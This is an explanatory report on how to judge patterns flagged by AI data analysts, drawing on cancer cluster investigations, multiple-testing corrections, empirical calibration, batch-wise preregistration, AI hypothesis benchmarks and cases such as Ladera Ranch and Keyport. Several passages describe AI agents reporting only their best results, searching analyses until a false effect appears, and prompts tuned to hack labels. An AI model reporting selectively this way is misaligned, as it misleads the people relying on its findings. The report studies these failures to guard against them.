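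An AI analyst that reports only its best results leaves its reader in the health department's position. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of them true, and reports one finding with a p-value below 0.001. The finding has about a 76% chance of being real if the agent's data were strong and about a 13% chance if they were weak. The p-value is the same in both cases, so the reader also needs to know the number of tests, the power and a plausible base rate. Savitz and Olshan wanted findings judged by the methods that generated them, but when an agent selects what to report, those methods include the selection.

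Pawitan and Sjölander use a cancer drug trial to show how much selection matters. The researchers compared the drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The lowest p-value was 0.007, for how well patients can function, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If another group that studies only this characteristic asked for the data on it, that group would make one test and could reasonably call the result significant. But if the original researchers had approached the group because the result looked good, the correction would apply again, since they could have approached specialists in any of the ten characteristics.

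In practice, nobody can keep track of who first mentioned a result to whom, and Pawitan and Sjölander conclude that no formal rule can settle such cases. The answer is usually clearer with an AI analyst. When a user asks an open question and the agent chooses which result to present, the agent is like the researchers who approach the specialists, so the correction should cover everything it tried.

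Publishing the full log would not be enough to let readers weigh each association themselves, as Rothman envisions, because few people can weigh 1,000 at once. Software could use the log to apply shrinkage or FDR control if the log records every test. Even then, the log leaves out the tests the agent would have run on different data, and Frane warns that correcting only for the tests an analyst ran can give a false sense of security.

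Rothman's later standard also favours adjustment for many automated searches, because most of the relationships in an indiscriminate search may be no better than random numbers. Yet researchers who use large databases still encounter his original advice against adjustment. *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application*, a guide to research with the patient-data platform TriNetX, presents that advice as an alternative to correction when it discusses large-scale analyses.

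Rothman's concern about missed findings still applies to AI analysts. An agent that reports only the results that pass a Bonferroni threshold could leave out most of the real effects in its data. If researchers are going to check the results, the agent can give them a longer list, as long as it includes the number of tests and an estimate of how many findings are false.

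## From a flagged pattern to a tested hypothesis

Health departments cannot afford a full study of every suspected cancer cluster. Foster and colleagues therefore describe a response in three increasingly expensive phases, so that an agency commits to years of work only if the cheaper checks are inconclusive.

### The three phases

In the first phase, a staff member talks with the caller and records which cancers the caller is worried about, how many cases there are, the patients' ages, the area and period, how the caller heard about the cases, and any suspected exposure. Callers often can't tell a cancer that began in an organ from one that spread there, and few know of every case in the area. Many inquiries end here, after the staff member gives the caller information about the known risk factors.

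In the second phase, the agency confirms the cases in the state's cancer registry, calculates rates and completes a form with ten questions about the cancer data and the local environment. If every answer is no, the agency sends the caller a written summary and adds the area to its routine monitoring. A yes to the first question leads to further assessment only if the answer to another question about the cancer data is also yes. If an answer about the environment is yes, the agency may bring in the water department or the environmental regulator even when the cancer rate is ordinary, because a polluted well needs attention anyway.

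Staff also check whether most of the cases in a ten-year window fell within a year or two, whether the patients' ages and tumour types are unusual, and whether neighbouring areas show the same pattern. Each check is another comparison, so the results can help an agency decide whether to continue but cannot confirm a cluster.

The third phase is an epidemiological study, for which Foster and colleagues describe several designs. A case series gathers details about each patient and looks for something they share, which is how the Boston doctors came to suspect DES. An ecological study compares average exposure and cancer rates between areas. It is cheap, but it cannot show that the people who became ill were the ones exposed. A case-control study compares patients' past exposures with those of similar people without the disease. It suits rare cancers, though it relies on people's memories. A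 cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people and may need 10 to 20 years or more to collect enough cases.

The filter works partly because agencies receive few inquiries. In a survey by Foster and colleagues, 53% of agencies received between one and five a year, and only 6% received more than 25. By contrast, outside users of AutoDiscovery generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in about four months. People couldn't review that many individually, as agencies do when they discuss an inquiry with a caller, so the early checks on an AI analyst's output would have to be largely automatic.

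### Fixing the case definition

Before a third-phase study begins, the agency writes a formal case definition that states the type of cancer, the population, the area and the period. Foster and colleagues allow investigators to revise the area before the analysis starts, for example when they learn that a contaminant reached more people than they had thought. Redrawing the area to include a few more patients who live just outside it would repeat the sharpshooter's error, because the boundary would depend on the cases rather than the exposure.

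Researchers who mine medical records also need case definitions, because a diagnosis code does not prove that a patient has the disease. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compares three definitions of invasive breast cancer in one database. Two rely on diagnosis codes alone, and the third also requires treatment. The study used appendicitis as a check, since the definition of breast cancer should not affect it. Patients who met the stricter of the two code-based definitions had 11% to 15% more appendicitis than those who met the looser one. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for the study's 18 tests, so they may be due to chance. Even so, an AI analyst that can choose among three definitions can pick from three versions of every result.

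### Why the cases that raise an alarm cannot test it

Suppose a city has 1,000 streets, each with an expected one case of a cancer per decade, and an investigator picks out the few that had five. If those excesses were due to chance, the same streets will average one case each in the next decade. An investigator who counts only the new cases will then find a significant excess, meaning four or more cases, on about 2% of them.

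If an investigator instead adds the new cases to the old ones, most of the false alarms will appear to pass a second test. The expected number of cases per street over twenty years is two, so six or more would be significant (p = 0.017). The chosen streets already have five, and 63% of them will have at least one more.

Discarding the original cases delays the answer and makes a real effect easier to miss. If the risk on a street were five times the normal level, the new decade's cases alone would show a significant excess about 73% of the time. A doubled risk would usually go undetected, and either way the residents would wait ten years for a result. Investigators can sometimes avoid the wait by studying other places with the same exposure, although nobody has yet confirmed the leukemia findings from Woburn or Toms River that way.

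Foster and colleagues therefore recommend a feasibility assessment before any study. The agency asks whether the data exist, whether it has the staff, and whether there would be enough cases to detect a plausible effect. A study has a 54% chance of detecting a doubled risk in an area where five cases are expected, and an 84% chance where ten are expected. Few neighbourhoods would be expected to have ten cases of a rare cancer. Where the numbers are too small, a descriptive case series may be all that is possible. A larger study that is unlikely to find anything could do harm, because residents and officials may take its negative result as evidence of safety.

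### Errors that no correction for multiple tests removes

Besides confounding, cluster investigators have learned to look for several sources of bias that a correction for chance leaves in place.

The reference population should resemble the local population in age, income and other things that affect cancer rates, but not in the exposure under suspicion. If the whole county drinks the same contaminated water, comparing one town with the rest of the county will hide the effect. Including the town's own cases in the reference figures also pulls the ratio toward 1. If a town has a fifth of the county's people and twice the risk of everyone else, comparing it with the whole county gives an SIR of 1.67 instead of 2. Foster and colleagues advise choosing the reference population before calculating the ratio, which stops an analyst from trying several.

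A town with an active screening programme can show an excess of cancer without any extra disease, because doctors find more cancers where they look harder. *Retinal Artery Occlusion and Incident Dementia* measured a similar effect in American health records. People with a blocked artery in the retina received a cataract diagnosis at 1.87 times the rate of other people. The researchers had chosen cataract as a condition the blockage should not cause, but a blockage sends people to eye doctors, who find cataracts. The ratio was 1.27 for a form of vertigo, which a neurologist may diagnose, and 1.10 for groin hernia, which has no link to either specialty. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1.

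Latency, the delay between exposure and diagnosis, limits which exposures could have caused a cancer. Foster and colleagues note that mesothelioma often kills people 30 years or more after they first breathe asbestos. They cite minimum latencies, drawn up for people exposed at the World Trade Center, of about 11 years for mesothelioma and 2.5 years for thyroid cancer. Investigators can use such figures to rule out cases quickly, since a factory that opened two years ago cannot have caused a cancer that takes a decade to develop. An AI analyst that correlates this year's pollution with this year's diagnoses will mostly test biologically impossible relationships, unless someone tells it to allow for the delay.

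Long latency also gives people time to move away, which tends to hide real clusters, unlike screening, which tends to produce false ones. Suppose contamination doubled the risk of a cancer in one area, but 60% of the exposed residents have since left and been replaced by unexposed people. The SIR falls from 2.0 to 1.4. With ten expected cases, the chance of detecting the excess falls from 84% to 33%.

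### Why bias matters more in large datasets

More data reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a study compares two equal-sized groups with identical true risks, but a flaw in the comparison makes one group's risk look 2% or 10% higher. The table shows how often the result would be significant at the 0.05 level, using the standard normal approximation.

| Cases in both groups together | With a 2% bias | With a 10% bias |
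|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 88% | Almost 100% |

A small bias hardly matters in a study of 100 cases, but in a study of 100,000 it produces a "significant" finding nearly every time. A stricter threshold barely helps, because a 10% bias in a study that large would typically put the estimate about 15 standard errors from zero, which passes a Bonferroni correction for any number of tests an agent could run.

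A street with five cancer cases is at the other extreme. If the expected number were wrong by 2%, and should have been 1.02 instead of 1, the p-value would rise only from 0.37% to 0.40%. The investigator's main concerns are chance and low power, though a badly wrong expected number would still matter. An AI analyst with millions of records has plenty of power, and its main concern should be bias. The cluster literature's warnings about small numbers therefore apply poorly to large datasets, while its warnings about screening, migration and reference populations become more important.

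### Negative controls and calibrated p-values

Researchers can measure bias by running their method on cases where they already know the answer. One such case is a negative control, a pair of things known or strongly believed to be unrelated. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of a comparison of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, in which the researchers also counted ingrown toenails. Neither drug should cause ingrown toenails, so a difference between the groups would point to a fault in the comparison.

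A control that is really an effect of the drug would spoil the test. *Objective study validity diagnostics* accepted a condition as a control only if it was missing from the labels of both drugs and of every other drug in their classes. The large study of blood-pressure drugs that supplied the data also required that nothing in the published literature or in spontaneous reports of side effects suggested a link.

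Empirical calibration uses many such controls to correct a p-value. The analyst runs the study's method on each one and records the logarithm of the estimated risk ratio, which would be zero on average if the method were unbiased. The average of these estimates, μ, shows how far the method leans in one direction. Their spread beyond what random error explains, σ, shows how much the bias varies from one outcome to another. The analyst then judges the finding of interest with

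z = (ln of the estimated ratio − μ) ÷ √(SE² + σ²)

where SE is the standard error. An ordinary test sets both μ and σ to zero.

*Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) found that most observational studies would report a significant result when there was no effect. A valid test would do so 5% of the time, and calibration restored that rate. The paper also applied the correction to the published literature and estimated that at least 54% of findings with p-values below 0.05 were not actually significant. The estimate is rough because it relies on an automated reading of papers and assumes that their biases resembled those in the experiment.

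In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, for example, Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) matched 399,615 Americans whose records mentioned a stress-related diagnosis with the same number whose records did not, and followed them for about seven years. People in the stress group were 20% more likely to develop hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps under the skin, with a confidence interval of 13% to 27%. That interval implies a p-value of roughly one in a billion, small enough to survive a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

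Curman and colleagues also checked 22 outcomes that stress should not affect, such as bunions and appendix removal. Ten differed significantly between the groups, although the average shift was only about 2%. One likely reason is that people with a stress diagnosis saw doctors 11.3 times a year, compared with 8.7 for the comparison group, so they had more chances to receive other diagnoses.

The published figures imply a μ of 0.020 and a σ of about 0.077. With these values, calibration lowers the skin disease's z-score from about 6.1 to 1.96, or (0.182 − 0.020) ÷ √(0.030² + 0.077²), and raises its p-value to 0.049. That is above the threshold of 0.00625, which the researchers had set because they were testing eight diseases. None of the 22 controls was significant after calibration.

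More records would not have made the finding significant, because they reduce SE but leave σ unchanged. However large this study had been, an increase in risk smaller than about 19% could not have reached even the 0.05 level.

The result depends on which controls the researchers choose. Curman and colleagues had planned only two and added the other 20 after peer review, when they already knew the main results. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) points out that the method also assumes the biases follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance the analyst can estimate correctly. This can fail, as in the retina study, where calibration based on conditions like groin hernia would have missed most of the bias that affected cataracts.

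The method has nevertheless become common in drug research. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*, which examined whether a diabetes drug is linked to a form of optic nerve damage, used 97 control outcomes. *Objective study validity diagnostics* used 11,716 combinations of two drugs and an outcome to test whether checks fixed in advance can identify unreliable studies. An AI analyst could run hundreds of controls on its own method with little extra work.

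A health department could use the same approach by calculating SIRs for cancers that the suspected chemical does not cause. If most of those SIRs were also raised, the likely explanation would be an underestimated population or unusually thorough diagnosis. This suggestion is an inference from the drug studies, and small counts would make it hard to apply to areas smaller than a county.

### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

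Calibration corrects for a biased comparison but not for an agent that tries many analyses and reports the best result. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) studied the second problem on its own by using randomized experiments, where only chance and the agent's search could produce a false result.

Researchers took real records from a shopping site, a beer-review site, an advertising site and Formula 1 racing, and randomly assigned the customers' products, reviewers, advertisements or drivers to a "treatment" that did nothing. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. A model had ten rounds to choose which background information to adjust for, such as a reviewer's past activity. It saw the estimated effect and the p-value after each round, and at the end it told an imaginary product team whether the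 effect was significant.

Models that saw all the data throughout reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments. He and colleagues then split the data into ten batches and made each model settle on its analysis of a batch before seeing its results. The model could use those results only to improve its analysis of later batches. The false-positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

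| Procedure | False positives, all eleven models together |
|---|---|
| Search on all the data | 11.1% |
| Analysis fixed before each batch | 6.8% |
| The model's first analysis, with no search | 7.5% |

The rate was above 5% even for the models' first analyses, so the fair comparison is between 11.1% and about 7%. When He and colleagues took the analyses that the models had proposed batch by batch, ran them all on the complete data and picked the most significant, the rate rose back to 8.8–12.1%. The protection therefore came from the order of events, not from any difference in the analyses the models proposed.

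These rates are far below the 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues found with their simulated employment programme, probably because He and colleagues gave the agents much less to choose from. The outcome and the population were fixed, and changing the adjustments in a randomized experiment usually moves the estimate only slightly.

The usual safe method is to search one part of the data and test on the rest. He and colleagues tried this by reserving three of the ten batches for the search. In experiments with a real effect, the batch-by-batch method gave confidence intervals 17% to 19% narrower than this split did, about the effect of having 50% more data, because every batch contributed to the final estimate.

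Cancer registries already receive new diagnoses in yearly batches. A department could fix its case definition and method and apply them to the next year's cases before revising them for the year after. Nobody has tested this for clusters, and part of the guarantee would be lost because the proof requires researchers to assign the treatment at random with known probabilities. Fixing the analysis in advance would stop the department from choosing its method to suit the cases, but a screening programme would still bias every batch in the same direction.

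### Reserving the next model

Many studies now use a language model to label the data, as EXPERIGEN does. A researcher can change the prompt until the labels support the preferred conclusion. Ordinary preregistration, in which the researcher commits to an analysis before collecting data, does little to prevent this, because the researcher can try out the model privately before registering.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes a way around this. The researcher settles on the prompts, settings and statistical tests using current models, publishes them along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs the study on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model is not yet available when the plan is published, the researcher cannot tune the prompts on it. Between August 2025 and May 2026,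 the median wait for a new model would have been 10.3 days.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, which is the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models and called a result "hacked" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

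Hacked results did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study, and six of the seven hacked results failed on the first model released afterwards. When a simulated researcher chose the most promising prompt, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of the hacks.

The diary result is weaker than it looks. The 53% threshold is loose for a test with 100 diaries, where significance would require 59%. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable runs (24%) crossed it. A hacked prompt crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, which is about the rate for any prompt on any model, so most of these hacks were probably noise. The result supports the protocol in one way, because the next model acted as a fresh test, but it gives little information about prompts that reliably steer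 a model, some of which might well work on its successor.

The protocol also protects only the labelling. If a pattern exists by chance in the underlying records, every future model that reads them correctly will find it again.

### From an association to a mechanism

A pattern that survives all this is still only an association. The excess of pleural cancer near Charleston was only an association until investigators linked it to the shipyard. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI systems go from noticing an association to explaining it.

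*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a set of 15 artificial datasets with 1 million to 10 million rows each. The datasets keep the variables and distributions of real ones, such as census and hospital records, but contain 351 planted causal relationships. For example, customers might become more likely to leave once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The datasets also contain decoys, variables that correlate with a cause but have no effect themselves. The AI system receives only the data and an outcome to explain. The evaluators then test each hypothesis by changing the variable in the hidden simulation and observing the result, which cancer cluster investigators cannot do with a real town.

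| System | Share of its hypotheses that were correct | Share of planted relationships found |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, the designers' own system | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 39% |
| AutoDiscovery | 21% | 38% |
| Correlation search | Almost none | 1% |

The correlation search scored so badly partly because a correct answer had to include the conditions under which the effect applies and its size to within 10%. HypAgent missed 172 of the planted relationships. In 119 of these (69%), it had found a relevant variable but misdescribed the relationship, usually by getting its form wrong. When the designers removed the stage in which HypAgent checks for confounders and for groups in which the effect differs, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 47% to 16%. More data raised HypAgent's overall score but did little to raise the scores of most other systems.

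These conditions are favourable because each dataset contains about 23 real relationships among roughly 60 variables, a much higher base rate than cancer investigators have ever encountered.

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark that requires AI agents to explain a relationship as well as find it. Its 300 tasks are based on mechanisms from published papers in 14 fields. An agent studies the data and writes an explanation. A good explanation should lead to correct predictions, so a separate language model, which sees the explanation but not the data, uses it to predict whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agent never saw.

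| Explanation given to the predicting model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, described in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| The best agent's explanation (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| A mismatched explanation from the benchmark's control | 38.1% | 39.9% |

The hard tasks are those where simple one-variable trends point in the wrong direction for most predictions. On these, the best agent scored closer to the mismatched explanations than to the true ones. Several other agents scored below the mismatched explanations, partly because Xie and colleagues scored a missing answer as if the agent had written nothing. Giving agents a summary of how the outcome varied with conditions raised accuracy by 10 points, so the agents had overlooked useful evidence in data they already had.

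Both benchmarks tested models older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Gunsilius and colleagues used, so current agents may well do better. The results still suggest that an agent that has found the right variable will often confidently give a wrong explanation of how it works.

### An order for the checks

No source sets out a complete sequence of checks for a pattern an AI analyst has flagged. The sequence below is an inference from the cluster guidelines and the research on AI analysts. It starts with the checks that take the least effort, and the first six need only data the researcher already has.

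1. **Find out how many analyses the agent tried.** Correct for all of them, or rerun the agent on random subsets of the data, as Gunsilius and colleagues did. If there is no log, treat the finding as a suggestion whose p-value means little.
2. **Confirm that the cases are real.** Foster and colleagues have agencies check reports against the registry, and the Los Alamos study also reviewed medical records.
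3. **Write down the definition.** State the outcome, population, period and reference group before any further analysis, as Foster and colleagues advise for a case definition.
4. **Look for an ordinary explanation.** Compare screening, visits to doctors, age and income between the groups, and check that the exposure came early enough to matter. The cataract result in *Retinal Artery Occlusion and Incident Dementia* shows how large the effect of extra visits can be.
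5. **Run the same method on negative controls.** If many of them are significant, calibrate the p-value with the method of Schuemie and colleagues. This matters most when the dataset is large and the effect is small.
6. **Calculate the power of a further test.** Foster and colleagues recommend this before any epidemiological study. If new data are unlikely to detect a plausible effect, keep the pattern under observation and don't report it as disproved.
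7. **Test it once on data the agent has not used.** Fix the analysis first, as He and colleagues did with each batch, and keep the test data where the agent cannot open them, as in Sargsyan's sandbox. If a language model labelled the data, repeat the labelling with a later model, as Thomas and colleagues propose.
8. **Test the explanation separately from the association.** Work out what it predicts under conditions nobody has examined, which is how Xie and colleagues score their agents, and then go and look. A company can often run an experiment, whereas a health agency usually has to find a second group of people with the same exposure.

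## Telling people about a pattern that may be nothing

The checks in the previous section can take years, and people usually hear about a pattern long before they are finished. Residents have often noticed it themselves, and a newspaper may already have published the number of cases. The health agency has to explain that it does not yet know whether anything is wrong and later, in most cases, that it found no excess or found one but could not identify the cause. An AI system that sends its user a list of correlations has the same task, and its report is often the first anyone hears of the pattern.

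### How agencies talk to residents

Foster and colleagues tell staff to listen and gather information before judging an inquiry, to log everything they do about it, and to say when they will call back. These early conversations largely determine whether residents trust the agency. Residents may also provide evidence, such as what a piece of land was once used for or how the population has changed.

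The guidelines also suggest explaining at the start that many investigations cannot link a cancer to an exposure, and that sometimes there is no link to find. The timing probably matters, because residents who first hear about small numbers and long latency after a two-year wait may see them as an excuse, when they could have taken them into account from the first meeting.

When staff report an SIR, they should explain where the observed and expected numbers came from and why they pooled five or ten years of cases. Any number of sick children sounds high to residents who don't know how many cases were expected.

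If the review gives no reason to continue, the agency still sends a written summary. It covers the local rates, how the agency looked into the concern, what it found, the known risk factors for the cancer and what will happen next, including any monitoring. When a whole neighbourhood raised the concern, Foster and colleagues suggest presenting the results at a community meeting before issuing a press release.

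Privacy law makes these conversations harder. Residents often bring a list or map of patients, but officials cannot publicly confirm whether anyone on it has cancer. Officials can give only totals, so the two sides cannot go through the cases together to see where their counts differ.

Some agencies publish short summaries for the public. Santa Cruz County, in California, reported that a review of childhood cancers from 1988 to 2022 looked more closely at the south of the county and found no statistically significant increase there over five years. It advised caution in interpreting the findings because these cancers are rare. San Diego County told residents of Carlsbad that only melanoma was slightly above the expected rate, and that this is common in beach towns.

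Such wording can change when others repeat it. In North Carolina, a state health department spokeswoman said there was not enough data to classify several teenagers' illnesses as a cancer cluster. The broadcaster WRAL headlined its story "State: Wake students' illnesses not a cancer cluster", which is a stronger claim. The mother of one of the teenagers thought hospital data had reached the registry too late, and that the state had therefore missed a rare chance to find a cause of Ewing sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue.

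### Why the guidelines speak of "unusual patterns"

The 2013 guidelines were about "suspected cancer clusters", while the title of the 2022 edition refers to "unusual patterns of cancer". Foster and colleagues introduced the phrase for situations that may deserve a closer look without meeting the formal definition of a cluster. Their example is a group of similar cancers along the pipes of a water system rather than within a boundary such as a census tract.

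The same edition narrowed the definition of a cluster, so more situations now fall outside it. The new phrase lets agencies take those situations seriously and say that a pattern is worth examining before they know whether there is an excess. However, some residents may still hear "unusual" as confirmation that something is wrong.

### Ladera Ranch

Families in Ladera Ranch, a community of about 26,000 people in Orange County, California, have reported six children with Ewing sarcoma, according to *Vice Chair Foley Calls on State to Expedite Review* (2026), a statement by county supervisor Katrina Foley. In 2024, the county's health agency asked the California Cancer Registry to look into similar concerns, and the registry found "no discernible pattern". After residents raised the issue again, the county asked for a new assessment, which was still under way in July 2026.

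State legislators and a residents' group describe the same cases differently. In a letter headed *Request for Joint Investigation into the Pediatric Cancer Cluster in Ladera Ranch*, the legislators counted at least six adolescents "connected to" the community since 2013. The residents' group, Ladera Health Watch, was more careful, calling its request "not a claim that a cancer cluster exists" in *We've requested a formal analysis from the California Cancer Registry* (2026).

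Many residents suspect the herbicides and pesticides used in landscaping. At a town hall in July, several people described cancer in relatives and pets, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Ladera Ranch residents voice concerns over cluster of rare child cancer cases* (2026). Bruce Blumberg of the University of California, Irvine, supports the idea of a link and cites data showing a correlation, according to KFI AM 640's *EPA Asked To Probe Child Cancer Cases In Ladera Ranch* (2026). Ladera Health Watch, in *The full picture*, cites the American Cancer Society as saying that Ewing sarcoma has no known environmental cause. Both could be right, because a correlation can exist without an established cause.

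Foley's statement does not give an expected number of cases, but a rough one can be calculated. About 3 in every million Americans under 20 develop Ewing sarcoma each year. If 9,000 of the community's residents are under 20, the expected number from 2013 to mid-2026 is about 0.36. The country could be divided into about 13,000 communities of this size, and the table shows how many would have as many cases by chance.

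| Confirmed cases | Probability in a community chosen beforehand | Communities out of 13,000 with at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 170 | 77 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,900 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 in 27,000 | About 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 in 450,000 | 0.03 |

Six confirmed cases would be hard to attribute to chance. But parents would also have noticed a cluster of any of a dozen or so other types of childhood cancer, and allowing for those raises the last figure to about 0.35. With four cases, several communities in the country would look the same by chance. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the registry confirms each patient's diagnosis and residence in Ladera Ranch.

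Voice of OC (2026) mentions a 23-year-old woman who died of the disease after spending years in the community with her boyfriend, who grew up in the area. Whether she is counted depends on the case definition. The KFI report also describes a child with synovial sarcoma, which is not in the Ewing family of tumours, the group Foster and colleagues give as an example of cancers to count together.

In October, *Is there a cancer cluster in Ladera Ranch?* (Blumenthal, 2026) reported that faculty and students at California State University, Fullerton, were helping a grassroots group test for contaminants. Such tests may find pollution that needs cleaning up, but they cannot show whether the number of cancer cases is unusual.

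The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Data Update* listed nine cases of the same family of cancers in Barnstable County, on Cape Cod, between 1995 and 2004, where the state's rates predicted 4.2. The SIR was 217, where 100 means as many cases as expected, with an interval from 99 to 412. The department called the difference borderline. Among people under 20 there were seven cases where 2.2 were expected, which the department called a significant excess.

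These figures show the size of the excess and the uncertainty. It would also help readers to know how many counties and cancers the state had examined. Massachusetts has 14 counties, and the probability that at least one would by chance have such a large excess of this cancer among young people is up to about 10%.

### Keyport

In Keyport, New Jersey, the number of reported cancers grew much faster than new cancers could have developed. In April 2026, Krosnowski (2026) described an NJ.com report of 41 cancers near the former Aeromarine landfill, 28 of them on First Street. By August, the residents' count was above 400, according to Trapani (2026) in *DEP to investigate multiple sites in Keyport, Union Beach*. In a second article, *Experts continue to say no pathway from contaminated Keyport landfill*, Krosnowski (2026) wrote that the reports included animals.

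A call for reports will always raise such a count, because it finds existing cases. Americans receive about 2 million cancer diagnoses a year, or roughly 6 for every 1,000 people. At that rate, Keyport's roughly 7,200 residents would have about 43 new cases a year, and 400 in a little over nine years. The residents' list may cover several decades, so the total alone can't show whether there is an excess.

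The concentration on First Street is more interesting but harder to judge. If 300 people live on and around the street, they would be expected to have 28 cases in about 15 years at the national rate. If only 100 people live there and all the cases occurred within five years, the expected number is 3, and 28 would be extraordinary. The expected number also depends on the residents' ages.

State officials announced within days of the first report that they would investigate (Stainton, 2026, *NJ health officials confirm probe of potential 'cancer cluster' in Keyport*). On 30 April, the New Jersey Department of Health published *Update on Keyport Sanitary Landfill at Aeromarine Industrial Park* (2026), which described the state's response and named the town's drinking water supplier. *Emerging Concerns About Potential Cancer Cluster in New Jersey*, a Rutgers page, noted that nobody had officially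 declared a cluster but that public health experts found the pattern concerning. In a letter published by his office, Representative Frank Pallone asked state and federal agencies for immediate action.

In August, experts presented another round of environmental tests, which again found no link between the landfill's contamination and anything people consume. Lawra Dodge, the president of an environmental consulting firm, told residents that the tests had not found "any gross contamination". In an opinion article, Tittel (2026) wrote that independent tests were finding dangerous contamination outside the landfill and blamed the state for decades of neglect. CBS News used an expert's view as its headline, *More testing needed to reach conclusion on alleged cancer cluster in Keyport*.

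Much of this disagreement arises because residents are counting cancers, while the environmental tests are meant to detect a route by which a chemical could reach people. Clean test results today cannot show that the number of cancers is normal, and they reveal little about what people were exposed to 30 years ago. A long list of cancers also does not show that the landfill caused them. The town could still have good reason to cap the landfill, since a 2010 state study found toxins leaking from it into the bay.

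### What "1 in 20" meant in Clyde

Over 11 years, children in and around Clyde, Ohio, developed four cancers of the brain and nervous system where 0.92 were expected, and ten cancers of all types where 5.3 were expected. According to a popular summary of the case, the state health department said the odds of this happening without a common cause were less than 1 in 20.

The figure is almost certainly a p-value, though many people would take it to mean a 95% chance of a common cause. If Clyde's children had the same risk as everyone else, the probability of four or more brain cancers would be 1.4%, and of ten or more cancers of any type, 4.4%. Both are below 1 in 20, but neither is the probability that the cases lack a common cause.

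If 10 of 1,000 such towns had a hazard that quadrupled the rate of childhood brain cancer, about five of them would have four or more cases, and so would about 14 of the other 990. Only about one in four of the towns that looked like Clyde would have a hazard, and the true base rate is probably lower than 1%.

News reports from the time attribute a more cautious statement to the state. According to an Associated Press story in the Press Herald, authorities declared a cluster because the number and type of diagnoses exceeded what was statistically expected for such a small population. That statement describes the excess correctly and makes no claim about its cause. The misleading version may have come from someone retelling the finding.

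*Questions outweigh clues to cancer cluster in Clyde* (Toledo Blade, 2009) was more dramatic, reporting that the department considered the local rate "off the charts". The usual formula gives a standardized incidence ratio of 1.9 for all childhood cancers (interval 0.9 to 3.2) and 4.3 for brain cancers (interval 1.1 to 9.7). If the ten cancers include the four brain cancers, the other six compare with about 4.4 expected, and an excess that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

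Investigators then spent three years testing wells, drinking water, air and radiation, and found nothing unusual. According to The Vindicator's *Ohio child cancers confound parents, investigators*, Robert Indian of the state health department said that the causes of the vast majority of childhood cancers are unknown. Toledo Blade's *Clyde residents deal with cancer in children* (2012) reported that the federal environmental agency published soil and water results from 13 dump sites in 2012, but still nobody had an explanation. A parent who believed that a common cause was 95% certain would see incompetence or a cover-up in those results, while one who had heard "about one in four, at best" would have been less surprised.

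### When "significant" becomes a verdict

Researchers also misread p-values. An earlier study gave psychologists and their students a result with a p-value of 0.01 and six interpretations of it, all false. None of the 44 students rejected all of them, and only six of the 30 instructors who taught statistics did.

Language models learn from text that people write, so they could pick up the same habits. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether models treat "statistically significant" as a yes-or-no verdict. They asked 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic three multiple-choice questions, 100 times for each wording and p-value.

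For one question, models had to choose the statement that best summarized a study in which two groups of cancer patients lived for an average of 8.2 and 7.5 months. The first group's average was higher whatever the p-value, but some models still answered that there was no difference. When the question did not specify that it concerned only the patients in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet gave this answer in 1,566 of 3,000 trials and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 770.

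Another question was whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with drug A, which had cured 52% of patients, or drug B, which had cured 44%. With no earlier evidence about the drugs, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. Most models gave different answers at those two p-values, often "A" at 0.049 and "it cannot be determined" at 0.051.

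McShane and colleagues then added to the prompt the American Statistical Association's warning against relying on a threshold. The warning did not help and may have made the answers worse. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model built to reason before answering, had the same problem on the drug questions.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current agents do much better on some statistical tasks. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly corrected their p-values, though they rarely put the corrected figure in the opening of the report. The older results still suggest leaving the word "significant" out of a report, as a precaution, and giving the estimate and its interval.

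A yes-or-no verdict can also mislead when the result is negative. A street with three cancers where one is expected has a p-value of 0.08, so a model that uses 0.05 as a cutoff might report no difference.

### How readers take uncertainty

People who write for the public often worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than as a numerical range.

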